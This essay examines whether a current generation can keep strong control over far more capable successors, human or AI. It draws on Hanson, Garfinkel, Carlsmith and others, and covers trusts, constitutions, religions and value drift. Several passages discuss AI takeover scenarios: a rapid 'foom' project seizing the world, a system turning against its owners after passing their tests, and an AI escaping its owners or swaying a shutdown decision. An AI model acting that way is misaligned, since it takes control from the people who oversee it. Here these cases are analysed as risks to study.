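# Whether current generations can keep control over far more capable future generations

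## The problem and what strong control means

The people who run the world grow old, and others whom they raised or trained take their places. The problem of intergenerational control is whether a generation could prevent this from ending its power. The economist Robin Hanson described the problem in August 2017, in an argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He wrote that each generation so far has had to accept slowly losing control of the world to the next. The old can save for a comfortable retirement, but they no longer rule, and wills, contracts and the commitments of organisations have not been enough to change that. Some people find this unacceptable and want a current generation, such as today's humans, to keep strong control over all later ones, biological or artificial, even after the later ones have become far more capable. Hanson called this problem "very hard,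 and not obviously worth solving".

The first of those judgements is about power and institutions, and the second is ethical. A person can accept either without the other. For example, someone might think that current generations could easily keep control but would be wrong to want it.

Here, a generation is a set of agents that hold power at about the same time and then give way to successors they produced, raised or built. Capability is how well an agent can achieve goals across many tasks, including economic, scientific, political and military ones. The capability gap is how far successors exceed, in capability, the generation that wants to control them.

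Hanson returned to the subject in a 2026 blog post, *AI is Acceleration*. He writes that descendants have always grown more capable relative to their living ancestors, until they could win most conflicts with them, and have changed their norms and values whether or not their ancestors approved. Stopping this, he says, would require ancestors to acquire "unprecedented powers over descendants". He cites no data for the pattern, though few people would contest it for families or ruling classes. It is less clear how far it applies to successors more capable than any human. Ancestors have lost partly because they aged and died, but even a generation that never aged would lose ground to such successors.

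Four kinds of successor matter here. Children are the familiar kind and the only one with a history. Genetically enhanced people would be children whose parents or doctors had selected or altered their genes to raise their abilities. An em, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves very nearly as that person would. Artificial minds are AI systems not copied from a brain. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expects the psychology of ems to stay near the range of human variation, so the gap between ems and ordinary humans would come mostly from speed and copying. That gap could still be very large, because a typical em in his account runs about a thousand times faster than a human and would experience a human overseer's monthly checks as eighty-three years apart.

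Some people object to calling an AI system a descendant because it has no DNA. Hanson answers in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is any similar later thing that an earlier thing causes, and that humans have long passed on culture without passing on genes. A reader of the post replied that people care about particular humans and about humanity, and seldom about descendants as such. That reply bears on how generous humans should be to AI systems, but not on the question of control, which depends only on who produced whom and who ends up with the power.

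### Strong control and its weaker relatives

Strong control is one generation's lasting power to decide what later generations do on matters it cares about, even against their wishes. A generation can delegate a great deal and still have strong control. In the robot-run world that Hanson imagines, machines make most of the concrete decisions, which require detailed knowledge of circumstances, while humans might still choose "key abstract, symbolic, and high-level policies". Humans there would have strong control if those policies held even when the machines, or later humans, wanted something else. Strong control can be tested only when there is disagreement. If a mother wanted her daughter to be a doctor and the daughter wanted that too, the outcome doesn't show whether the mother had any power over it.

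Most ways of affecting later generations fall well short of strong control, and even the weakest is hard to achieve. Hanson asks his readers to imagine standing in a river and trying to noticeably affect someone standing in it miles downstream, where it meets the ocean. Splashing does nothing. A torch warms the water only for a moment, and a dam holds only until it overflows. Rivers are stable and absorb disturbances, and Hanson thinks much of society does the same. For example, if one more sandwich shop opens in a city, some shop may soon close. A sturdy bottle might reach the person downstream, and a new channel that took the river to a different stretch of coast might also affect them, if anyone could dig it.

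In Hanson's account, the influences that last tend to be things that accumulate or that people find hard to change, such as an innovation (unless someone else would soon have made it), a constitution, a language or a body of law. Over billions of years, by far the most common way to influence the distant future has been to have offspring who have offspring. Hanson infers from how common this is that it works. That is plausible if it means that descendants resemble their ancestors. But a person with forty great-grandchildren has many chances to influence the future without any say over how those descendants turn out.

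Current generations can gain some control over the future by investing. Whenever investments earn more than the economy grows, a fund that reinvests its returns comes to own a rising share of the world's wealth. At a return of 5 per cent in an economy that grows by 3 per cent, the share multiplies about 47 times in two centuries. Hanson adds the condition that the saver can reliably influence how people later spend the returns, and the whole problem of control is whether that condition can be met. Without that influence, the saver still owns wealth, which may pay for a comfortable retirement while others make every large decision.

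Shareholders already face a mild version of this problem. Hanson pointed out in 2017 that most firms, cities and nations are smarter and much more powerful than most individuals, yet law, competition, social norms and politics keep them largely under control. He counts them as under control because none has destroyed the world, and because outsiders can profit from them and influence them through boards, elections and voting stock. This standard is meaningful but modest, because the same institutions were in place while each generation lost control of the world to the next.

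Someone with a veto or an off switch can stop things but can't choose what happens instead, so a successor who decides which proposals come up can get around it. A capable successor may also talk the holder out of using it. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) formally studies when a person with an off switch really controls an AI system. It requires the system to follow the person's instructions fully and not to inappropriately influence the decision to disengage. From these conditions the paper builds a property called shutdown instructability, and it proves that any system with this property benefits the user and preserves the user's control. Designers can aim for this property, but achieving it is harder, and the new algorithm the paper proposes relies on notions such as vigilance and caution, which already involve value judgements. The paper also considers only one user and one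 system, whereas between generations the person holding the switch eventually dies and a successor inherits it.

Obedience gives more control than a veto because whoever obeys carries out someone else's positive choice. Its two weaknesses as a basis for lasting power are that the obedient party can stop being willing to obey, and that someone must be alive to give orders about circumstances nobody foresaw. If successors permanently followed a dead generation's instructions, whatever they themselves came to want, that would be strong control, but it is hard to say what would keep them obeying.

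A generation whose successors share its values gets what it wants without having any power over them, but it has no recourse if they stop agreeing. The exception would be a generation that could fix its successors' values so that they could not change them. Hanson considered that possibility in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about rapid AI progress. Either every team designing AI systems would have to agree on good values, or the first successful team would have to use good values and then stop all the others. He called this approach "value totalitarianism", doubted that it was feasible, and compared it to raising children to be so committed to certain teachings that they can no longer question them. He still thought it belonged on the list of possible responses. C. S. Lewis had recognized the asymmetry between generations much earlier. *The Choice Transition*, an essay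 on what steers history, quotes him as writing that if one age ever gained the power to make its descendants what it pleased, everyone who lived afterwards would be "the patients of that power".

Three ordinary relationships show the differences.

| | Parent of an adult child | Founder of a trust | Shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticeable influence | The child keeps the parent's language and some habits | The trust pays for a hospital that the town would otherwise lack | An angry letter makes the managers explain a plan |
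| Ownership and income | The parent lives on savings | The founder draws an income from part of the fund | Dividends arrive, whoever runs the firm |
| Veto or off switch | The parent refuses to pay for a house or a course | The founder, while alive, can dissolve the trust | Holders vote down a merger |
| Obedience | The child does as the parent says, while willing | Trustees follow the deed as they read it | Managers carry out a resolution |
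| Shared values | The child wants the same things unasked | Trustees believe in the cause | Managers want the firm to prosper too |
| Strong control | The parent's choice of faith or career binds children and grandchildren who object | The deed settles what trustees do in every later century, in cases the founder never imagined | Today's holders set policy for all later managers and owners |

Nobody is reliably in the bottom row. The founder comes closest, because courts will enforce a deed after its author dies, but the judges also belong to later generations.

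### Whether there is any control to lose

People who worry about AI often say that humanity might lose control of its future. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* that, in a fairly strong sense, humanity has never had that control. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would displace hunting and gathering, or that larger states, widespread slavery, more disease and stricter hierarchies would follow. Nobody chose the modern world either, and hardly anyone understood it as it came. No generation can choose the future as long as competition is strong or societies drift at random. Garfinkel allows for exceptions, such as the early Christians, whose influence has lasted.

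Farming shows how a change on that scale can happen without anyone's consent. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi explains that farmers got more food from a given area than foragers did, so they could support more people and tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. The early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have refused to take up farming if anyone had been able to offer them the choice. Because nobody made that choice, Assadi rejects Jared Diamond's description of agriculture as humanity's worst mistake.

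Garfinkel then offers three more specific versions of the worry. If things go badly with AI, even the most powerful people may have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings. Future people may be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in. Or humanity may have, and miss, a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating strongly and then locking some things in.

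Only the missed chance concerns strong control. People could lose control over their own lives without any change in their control over later generations. Garfinkel's example is the film *The Matrix*, whose inhabitants may have almost as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but certainly have much less over their own lives. Future people could also be well satisfied in a world that their ancestors had no say in shaping. Alignment means making an AI system want, or reliably do, what its makers or users intend, and none of the three versions depends on a failure of alignment. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed mainly because of politics, and a chance to coordinate over AI could be lost for the same reason. Garfinkel adds that missing the chance is bad only if the generation that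 seized it would have chosen better than the default, and whether control is worth having in that sense is a separate question.

One reader replied that humanity can lose the potential to control its future without ever having controlled it. Another suggested that AI will take control one way or the other, so shaping that transition is humanity's first and last opportunity to control its future. This stronger claim is less likely to be true, as the second reader conceded, but it would matter so much if true that most work on AI risk might reasonably proceed as if it were.

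The reply about potential is logically sound, and Garfinkel himself had allowed for it with his missed chance. Whether the potential exists is an empirical question. History is a poor guide to the answer because, as Assadi notes, the technology for a world government that could solve global coordination problems did not exist for most of it. AI systems whose goals never changed, or leaders who never aged, might hold a course that no earlier civilisation could. *The Choice Transition* attributes the difficulty to shortfalls in foresight, concern for the distant future, and the ability to coordinate. Humanity has a little of each, so the essay treats the shortfall as one of degree. Its best guess is that some agent or coalition will very likely overcome it at some point, though it grants that foresight may never catch up with a world that keeps growing more complex.

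The need for strong control also depends on who counts as "humanity". If the word covers people of every period, humanity could steer its future with each generation making its own choices and then handing over to the next, and no generation would need power over another. If it means only the people alive now, they would need strong control unless their successors happened to agree with them. One participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's post realised partway through that they had been reading the phrase in this narrower sense. The agent that ends up steering the future need not be human at all.

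### Foom and the case for waiting

Much of the fear of losing control to AI comes from a different scenario, nicknamed "foom". In it, a small AI project finds an important innovation in the design of its system. The better system helps the project find several more, while the rest of the world improves much less. Within hours to months, the project becomes better than everyone else combined at stealing resources or at improving itself, and in effect it takes over the world. Hanson debated this scenario with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks it far more likely than Hanson does.

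They disagree mainly about how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. Yudkowsky expects a few key insights to carry one system far beyond all the others. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson pointed to the record of other inventions in response. The best locomotive of each period improved in many steps, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. Similarly, the few most cited papers in every academic field account for a fairly small fraction of the field's citations. In *AI Risk Again*, from 2023, he lists what else a foom requires. The project must keep its innovation from its rivals throughout, manage enormous problems of internal coordination, and have a system that acts on plans of its own. For the outcome to be a catastrophe, the system must also turn against its owners' goals after passing their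 tests. Hanson grants that farming and industry may each have begun with a single innovation, but notes that large parts of the world then grew together. These arguments from precedent justify a low probability, but Hanson agrees that they do not rule the scenario out.

The problem of generations can arise without a foom, a sudden and rapid jump in AI capability. Even if AI systems improved gradually, many firms sold them at similar prices, and no system ever mounted a coup, humans could still find after some decades that their successors made every important decision, much as old people find now. A foom could even produce strong control, if the system that won stayed obedient to its owners.

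Hanson wrote in 2017 that society at large, as distinct from the teams building AI, should worry about AI risk mainly because of either the chance of a foom or a desire to rule later generations. If a foom is unlikely, early work on the risk may be worth much less to society. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he argues that without a foom, an AI system that stops answering to its owners is like a management that stops answering to its investors. The owners have good reason to prevent this because they would lose by it. Outsiders can rely on competition, and on liability insurance where bystanders might suffer. Waiting also helps because engineers learn to control a technology mostly by working with concrete versions of it, and money invested now will pay for more research later. Nobody in 1500 could have done much about twentieth-century weapons. A foom would undermine this reasoning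 because people could act only before it started. The desire to control later generations also undermines it, because the ordinary institutions Hanson relies on have never provided such control, and anyone who wants it must build something new. He treats the fear that the world's values will drift as a general fear of change, like older fears about immigration or giving the young too much freedom, and thinks people who hold it should try to slow change of every kind. A separate argument is that AI might speed up the drift.

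The case for waiting also depended on a long timetable. In 2016 Hanson, an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, estimated that robots able to do almost all jobs were two to four centuries away, and that ems would arrive within roughly one. He based the robot estimate on asking experienced researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way, with no noticeable acceleration, which implies a total of 200 to 400 years if the pace stays constant. In 2019 he still expected at least a century.

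By late 2026, AI has already automated mathematics, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which presents lectures by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects AI research to start being automated too, with much faster gains within a year or two. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that outperform the most capable people at nearly every task and think much faster.

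Hanson's timetable now looks far too long, which weakens the case for waiting even if he is right about foom. He said in the AI Impacts interview that it makes sense to build up a research field only shortly before it is needed, and on Christiano's dates it is needed now. Hanson wrote in 2026 that we had not learned much more about the social effects of AI from recent events. That may be true of how generations lose control, but it cannot be true of when. People who are now adults may face a capability gap that he had expected only their remote descendants to face.

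Some people who build AI systems already expect to hand over control. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that many people there regard handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She relies on conversations, and the view is far from unanimous. In *Being Against Handoverism*, a round-up of the dispute, thezvi reports that the AI researcher Jan Leike disavows the idea, and that another, Boaz Barak, wants humans to stay in charge with the help of AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

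## Whether descendants keep their ancestors' values and plans

A generation with no power over its successors could still get much of what it wanted if they kept its values or continued its plans out of habit or respect. People have long tried to arrange both through their families and wills, and the results are easier to check than most claims about the future.

### What parents pass on

Children tend to care about the same things as their parents. *Does the Apple Fall Far from the Tree?* (Ferber, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 49 reports on life goals. Parents who cared about wealth, image and status tended to have children who did too, and the same was true of personal growth, close relationships, community and health. Children also leaned towards wealth and status when their parents frustrated their psychological needs, for example by inducing guilt or withdrawing love. Few of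 the studies followed families over time, so Ferber and colleagues do not conclude that parents caused these patterns.

In PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*, the political scientist Pete Hatemi complains that his field "simply treated parent-child correlation as evidence of parent-to-child transmission". But parents also pass on genes, which could produce the same correlation.

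Researchers try to separate the effects of genes and upbringing by comparing twins. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin share their upbringing to the same degree, any extra resemblance between identical twins must come from genes. If the correlation on some value is r₁ between identical twins and r₂ between fraternal twins, genes account for 2(r₁ − r₂) of the differences between people, and a common home accounts for 2r₂ − r₁. The remainder, 1 − r₁, comes from experiences the twins do not share and from measurement error. For example, if the correlations are 0.45 and 0.25, genes account for 40 per cent of the differences, the home for 5 per cent and everything else for 55 per cent.

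Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of values. Genes accounted for between 24.5 and 85.7 per cent of the differences between people, and growing up in the same home generally accounted for less. For *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) collected self-ratings on eight values from 399 pairs of twins aged seven to eleven, 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers. Parents and children resembled each other mainly because of their genes, while most of the differences between people came from experiences that family members do not share. These children were young, so years of living away from home can't explain the result. *Values in Middle Childhood*, a twin study of seven-year-olds, also supports the view that values form earlier than psychologists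 used to assume.

Twin studies may understate parents' influence on their children. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* describes an analysis of IQ that included adopted children, foster parents and spouses as well as twins. The estimated genetic share was 0.56 using twins alone but 0.33 using the fuller data, with another 0.27 attributed to cultural transmission. The genetic estimate fell partly because identical twins share more of their environment than fraternal twins do. Estimates for values might need a similar correction. Twin studies also cannot detect the effect of anything that every family in a society passes on, such as a common language.

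Correlations between parents' and children's values do not measure drift. If every child in a country ends up ten points less religious than their parents on a hundred-point scale, the correlation is perfect, yet a country that starts with an average of seventy falls to twenty after five generations.

Genetic inheritance is a poor way to control descendants' values, because parents have never been able to choose which genes they pass on. Parents who could select or edit genes might gain some choice. An em, or emulated human brain, would begin with all the values of the person whose brain was copied. An artificial mind would inherit no values in this way, so its makers would have to rely on training, which seems to be the least effective part of passing values to children.

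### Constitutions, trusts and the dead hand

Written plans can be more exact than upbringing, and a state can enforce them. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and estimated a life expectancy of about nineteen years. Only around a fifth last fifty years. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that every constitution should lapse after nineteen years, because by then most of the adults alive at its adoption would be dead. The three researchers found that constitutions last longer when many groups take part in making them, and when they are detailed and easy to amend. But an easily amended constitution survives by letting later generations change it, which weakens its founders' control.

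When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions covering the next two hundred years. The towns were to lend the money at 5 per cent to young married craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 in a century, and wanted each town to spend £100,000 of that on public works. He expected the other £31,000 to grow to about £4 million by the end of the second century, and let the town and state decide how to use it.

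When the trusts ended in 1990, Boston had nearly $5 million and Philadelphia a little over $2 million. The £4 million Franklin had projected for each would have been about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day, so both funds fell well short even before adjusting for inflation. Apprenticeship had declined as factories spread, and the managers ran out of suitable borrowers. Boston's managers turned to ordinary investments, and Philadelphia's lent mainly for mortgages in the trust's last fifty years. The money lasted and did some good, including funding a trade school in Boston, but the lending scheme central to Franklin's plan did not survive the change in the economy.

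The law limits such plans too. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities in English and American law, a gift to a future person is void unless that person's right to it is certain to be settled within twenty-one years of the death of someone alive when the gift was made. In practice, a donor can control who receives the property for about one lifetime plus twenty-one years. Charitable trusts may last forever, but a doctrine called cy-près (Norman French for "as near") lets a court give the money a new purpose when the old one becomes impossible or impracticable.

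The law has also restricted how long wealth can accumulate after its owner dies. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by the blogger Ivan Vendrov, quotes remarks in which Hanson blames a British court ruling of the late 1800s for stopping foundations from reinvesting their returns indefinitely, out of fear of "the dead hand of the past". Parliament had passed the best-known English restriction in 1800, after the merchant Peter Thellusson left most of his fortune to accumulate until all his living descendants had died. In 2009 Parliament removed that limit for most private trusts, and several American states have abolished the rule against perpetuities. The law may be becoming more permissive toward such long-term plans, but later legislators could reverse both changes.

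### Religions that have lasted

The great religions are the best counterexample. Jews still study the Torah, Buddhist monks follow a code more than two thousand years old, and Christians recite a creed that bishops drew up in the fourth century. No constitution or trust has lasted nearly as long. Writing may have helped. In a post that Bored Reading excerpts, Hanson observes that religions with sacred texts resisted changes to their dogmas and social rules better than religions had before writing. These religions also recruit and train their own interpreters in every generation, and many keep children close to other believers.

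The founders of religions still did not get everything they might have wanted, because later believers reinterpreted the same texts. Church councils condemned lending at interest for centuries, but the Vatican now has a bank. In 1965 the Catholic Church endorsed the kind of religious freedom that nineteenth-century popes had denounced.

Failed religions are also easy to forget. Manichaeism had scriptures, missionaries and followers from North Africa to China, but it died out after roughly a thousand years. Someone who founded a religion in the third century could not have known whether it would last. The surviving religions show that a few beliefs and practices can last for millennia if each generation is willing to accept them. That is much more than noticeable influence but less than strong control, because believers can usually leave, and those who stay can reinterpret what they inherit.

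### The argument from accelerating change

All this evidence comes from times when the world changed slowly or fairly slowly. Hanson expects faster change. His 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion* argued from three long trends: humanity's total power has grown, its growth has sped up in a few big jumps, and values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. If lifespans stay the same or lengthen, each person lives through more change than their ancestors did, and the old end up sharing the world with more powerful younger people whose values they dislike. Hanson replaced "machines" with "descendants" in a warning by the AI researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, and claimed that the warning worked just as well.

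In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he put the argument in a form that leaves AI out altogether:

1. Human culture is very plastic.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change.
3. Those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.
4. Our descendants will therefore soon have very different values, and if this happens soon enough, people alive today will be in conflict with them and will be the weaker side.

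If values change by about the same amount each time the economy doubles, how much they change during a person's adult life depends on how many doublings occur in that time. The table uses sixty years as the length of an adult life.

| Time for the economy to double | Doublings in 60 years | Total growth in 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years, as in the farming era | 0.06 | 4 per cent |
| 15 years, a little faster than in recent decades | 4 | 16-fold |
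| 3.6 months, fifty times faster than that | 200 | about 10⁶⁰-fold |
| 1 month | 720 | more than 10²¹⁶-fold |

On this reckoning, a modern adult sees about 67 times as much change as a medieval peasant did, and someone in an economy that doubled every month would see 180 times as much as the modern adult. Nobody could really live through 720 doublings, though. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms, and it is hard to imagine an economy growing to far more than 10⁸⁰ times its present size. Any period of monthly doubling would therefore have to be short, but even two years of it would bring 24 doublings, as many as six adult lives at the present rate.

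These changes would seem slower to faster minds. To the fast ems described earlier, a month would feel longer than a sixty-year adulthood, so they would see the economy double less than once over such an adulthood. For them, the world would be more stable than ours is for us. The changes would shock slow observers, and ordinary humans would be the slowest.

### How well the premises hold up

Human plasticity is the easiest premise to accept. People with much the same genes have run societies with and without slavery, kings, infanticide and human sacrifice. The range has limits, since psychologists find the same core values in very different cultures, and people mostly differ in how they rank them. That may still be enough variation for Hanson's argument, because a person can find their grandchildren's society abhorrent even if they and their grandchildren all value security, kindness and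 achievement.

The link between economic growth and changes in values is weaker than it looks. As a rough test, Gallup's polls show that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 to 70 per cent between 1996 and 2021, while the American economy somewhat less than doubled, but opinion on whether abortion should be legal moved very little. Values may change at some average rate per doubling of the economy, but parents could not use that rate to predict whether the values they cared about most would be lost. The longer record contains only a few great transitions, and a correlation across three or four cases is weak evidence for a law.

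Garfinkel thinks that changing values did not drive most long-run change. In his view, new technology favoured certain kinds of society, those societies spread, and many of the changes in values followed. For example, people did not take up farming because they had become less egalitarian or more accepting of slavery. He guesses that if technology and the economy had not changed, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. He grants that some cultural differences persist for reasons other than technology or economics. Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for over a thousand years, and vegetarianism has long been far more common in India than in China.

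If Garfinkel is right, values change with growth, as Hanson says, but shaping children's values would do little to control the future. Foragers could have raised children who were entirely loyal to the foraging life, and farmers would still have taken their land. For that way of life to last, their descendants would have had to stay competitive while keeping those values.

The argument depends most on its forecast of faster growth. The doubling time of the world economy has already fallen from about a thousand years to under twenty, so another fall of that size has a precedent. The precedent is little help in predicting when that might happen, and growth in the richest countries has shown no sustained acceleration for well over a century. At the current pace, the economy doubles four times during a sixty-year adulthood, which produces roughly the generation gap that people already live with.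 AI that can do most human work is the most likely cause of much faster growth, and the progress described earlier makes the forecast more plausible now than when Hanson made it. If AI is the cause, the humans in the argument would encounter machines before any very strange human descendants.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on older people's views staying fixed. People change their minds as they age, and many grandparents have come to accept things that once shocked them. This narrows the gap between generations a good deal at four doublings per lifetime, but at 200 it would help very little unless people were willing to change so much that their younger selves would hardly recognise them.

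### Cultural drift

Since about 2024 Hanson has worked on a different reason to expect values to change, which he calls cultural drift and which does not require faster growth. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 conference talk in which he said he was scared, "because this is a really big fundamental problem".

Hanson sets out the theory in *Our Big Oops*. Humans owe their success to copying one another's behaviour. Behaviours that work spread and displace those that do not. This form of natural selection needs many variants, strong selection among them, surroundings that change slowly, and variants that change little at random. If these conditions get bad enough, a culture drifts away from what it needs to survive.

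In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview that Vendrov published, Hanson compares the present with 1700. Most people then lived in one of hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people. War, famine and disease destroyed cultures that went wrong, and their neighbours took over. The economy doubled about once in a thousand years, and each generation tried to do things as the last had done. Since then, nation-builders have merged the peasant cultures into one or two hundred national ones, and elites everywhere have come to share a single culture. Rich, healthy and peaceful societies rarely die. The economy now doubles in under twenty years, and since about 1900 cultural leaders have deliberately tried to change values. In surveys Hanson has run, the young win at least three-quarters of the conflicts between young and old.

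Hanson argues that norms can evolve poorly even if innovation has never been faster, because whole cultures must share them. Technology and business methods still evolve well because one firm can try a new machine while its rivals wait to see what happens. A single family can't easily try a new marriage system or a new age for finishing school, so norms of that kind improve only when whole cultures compete, and few separate cultures remain. He draws a parallel with biology, where more of today's life descends from species in small, fragmented habitats such as reefs and rainforests than from species in large open ones.

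Hanson expects population to peak and then fall, innovation to stop as population falls, and small religious groups with many children to inherit the world. The Amish number about 400,000 and have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate they would reach 400 million in two centuries and eight billion in a little under three. Hanson says such groups do not value open intellectual inquiry, which is what he values most in his own culture.

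Vendrov accepts much of the diagnosis but doubts the forecast. He finds the history of invention too patchy for any model with population as its main input, and his first reaction to a world of Amish descendants was that it didn't sound so bad. Hanson's expectation about innovation draws on the work of the economist Charles Jones, who describes his own results as a possibility and "not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation much less dependent on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

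The evidence for drift is uneven. Low fertility is a clear case of behaviour that shrinks the population practising it. Hanson also lists drug addiction, excessive regulation and overspending on medicine, but these could have many causes other than drift. He admits that any count of cultures depends on which differences one treats as important. Vendrov also notes that the argument is close to circular, because Hanson thinks the wish to protect cherished values against selection is part of what is killing the culture that holds them.

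Cultural drift is hard to reconcile with the 2023 argument, since it implies a shrinking economy rather than growth fifty times faster. Hanson, quoted by Vendrov, suggests that cheap human-level AI might arrive before the decline goes too far, with machines replacing the missing people. He doubted that it would come in time, but events since then have weakened the case for that doubt. Even if machines kept the economy growing, that would not by itself stop the drift in norms. In *Our Big Oops*, he expects AI to add to selection among cultures only if AI systems are free to develop their own cultures, which is not what people who want strong control intend.

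Hanson's remedies would also be hard for people to accept. *Your conscience is not a moral oracle* names three: let capitalism run everything, govern small groups through markets where people bet on how well the group will adapt, or govern a large group through markets where people bet on some distant goal, such as a million people living in space. Each would have people trust prices over conscience, on the grounds that conscience mostly reflects genes and upbringing. In October 2026 he was still looking for a remedy, and wrote that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless someone finds a way to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". Choosing by conscience is what most people would mean by passing on their values, so the remedies might save a civilisation but not the values its members wanted to keep.

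In the interview, he advises people with more modest aims to pick the few things they care about most and attach them to something that will survive anyway. The Amish have done roughly this. They pass on their way of life very successfully by keeping their distance from everyone else, but this leaves them with little influence over the rest of the world.

### How exact the inheritance has to be

Yudkowsky has argued that even a slight drift in values would make the future far worse. His thesis, the fragility of value, is that any future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance of human values will contain "almost nothing of worth". People value many things at once, and losing just one could be enough to cause this. A civilisation without boredom, for instance, might replay its single best experience for ever. Losing other values might lead it to put everyone in a machine that simulates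 a good life, or to fill the galaxy with flourishing creatures that feel nothing.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) identifies a version of Goodhart's law as the best candidate for an argument behind the thesis. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree in ordinary cases, but an extremely powerful optimiser searches far beyond those cases, where the two may be unrelated. The best possible future by one standard could then be no better than a random one by the other.

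Whether this happens depends on the kind of error. Suppose the optimiser's score for each option is the option's true value plus an error. If true values and errors both follow bell curves of the same width, centred on zero, an option that scores 100 has an expected true value of 50, and one that scores 1,000 has an expected true value of 500. Half the score is error on average, but harder optimisation still helps. If extreme errors are instead far more common than in a bell curve, an enormous score nearly always comes from an enormous error, and the expected true value falls towards zero. Nobody has shown which of these cases better describes a small difference in values. Carlsmith agrees that the thesis needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down, and he cites the researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference.

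Carlsmith is more interested in what would follow if the thesis were true. The argument from Goodhart's law doesn't limit which differences in values count, so it applies to differences between humans too. Some of his friends would be content with the experience machines that Yudkowsky thinks would empty the future of value. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to end suffering. They have similar brains and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Humans might converge if they all reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Taken to its conclusion, the reasoning implies that people can't trust even their later selves, because reading a book might change their values.

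He does not hold this view, and thinks many humans would do far better with the future than a machine with arbitrary goals. A reader of the essay pointed out that if every additional agent with different values made things worse, ordinary population growth would be a disaster. Few people would prefer a world of 800 million to one of eight billion just to have a larger share of power. The conclusion depends heavily on a single agent taking everything and then optimising without limit. When many agents hold some power, a parent can do quite well in a world run by children who disagree with them.

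The fragility thesis therefore gives advocates of strong control less support than they might hope for. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, even ordinary children's values differ too much from their parents', and only an exact, unchanging copy of someone's values would be good enough. If value is more robust, some drift is acceptable, and the case for strong control depends on how far successors' values are likely to drift.

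### Whether drift in AI differs in kind

Hanson thinks people have no good reason to fear artificial successors more than human ones. As Carlsmith describes it in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the view Hanson attacks holds that AI systems are more likely than future humans to kill people, overthrow governments and take property, and also more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson rejects both claims. In 2023 he asked his followers about this, and most said they worried far more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans because humans would still share more of their values. He found that they could hardly explain why.

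Garfinkel's explanation is that human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and AI systems need not have these biases. Paul Christiano holds a similar view. However far a human culture drifts, its members will still feel pain, and nearly all of them will have been cared for as infants. An artificial mind could in principle want anything. People who replied to the 2012 comment argued more bluntly that human generations have disagreed about gods and about whom it is acceptable to kill, but none has wanted to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware.

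Hanson accepts this in principle, but replies that in practice AI systems will for some time take on social roles that humans hold or once held, and that those roles will keep them fairly close to human values. He adds that human culture has no obvious limits either, that genetic engineering will loosen the biological limits, and that emulated humans may be able to edit their own brains. Today's leading AI systems also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with a great deal of human culture and are less likely to begin at a random point among all possible minds. But learning from human writing doesn't guarantee that they share human values, because a system can learn to predict what people say about kindness without being kind.

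The twin studies count against the suggestion, sometimes made, that we raise an AI system like a child. If parents and children agree mainly because they share genes, then upbringing adds only a little to a brain already inclined toward the parents' values, and the same upbringing might produce very different values in a different kind of mind. Training can change an AI system in ways that no parent could change a child, and whether it could stop drift altogether depends on design. According to one reply to Hanson, the makers of an AI system also cannot avoid choosing its values. A parent who declines to indoctrinate a child leaves a human nature to develop, but a developer who declines to specify an AI system's values still decides them through the data and the training.

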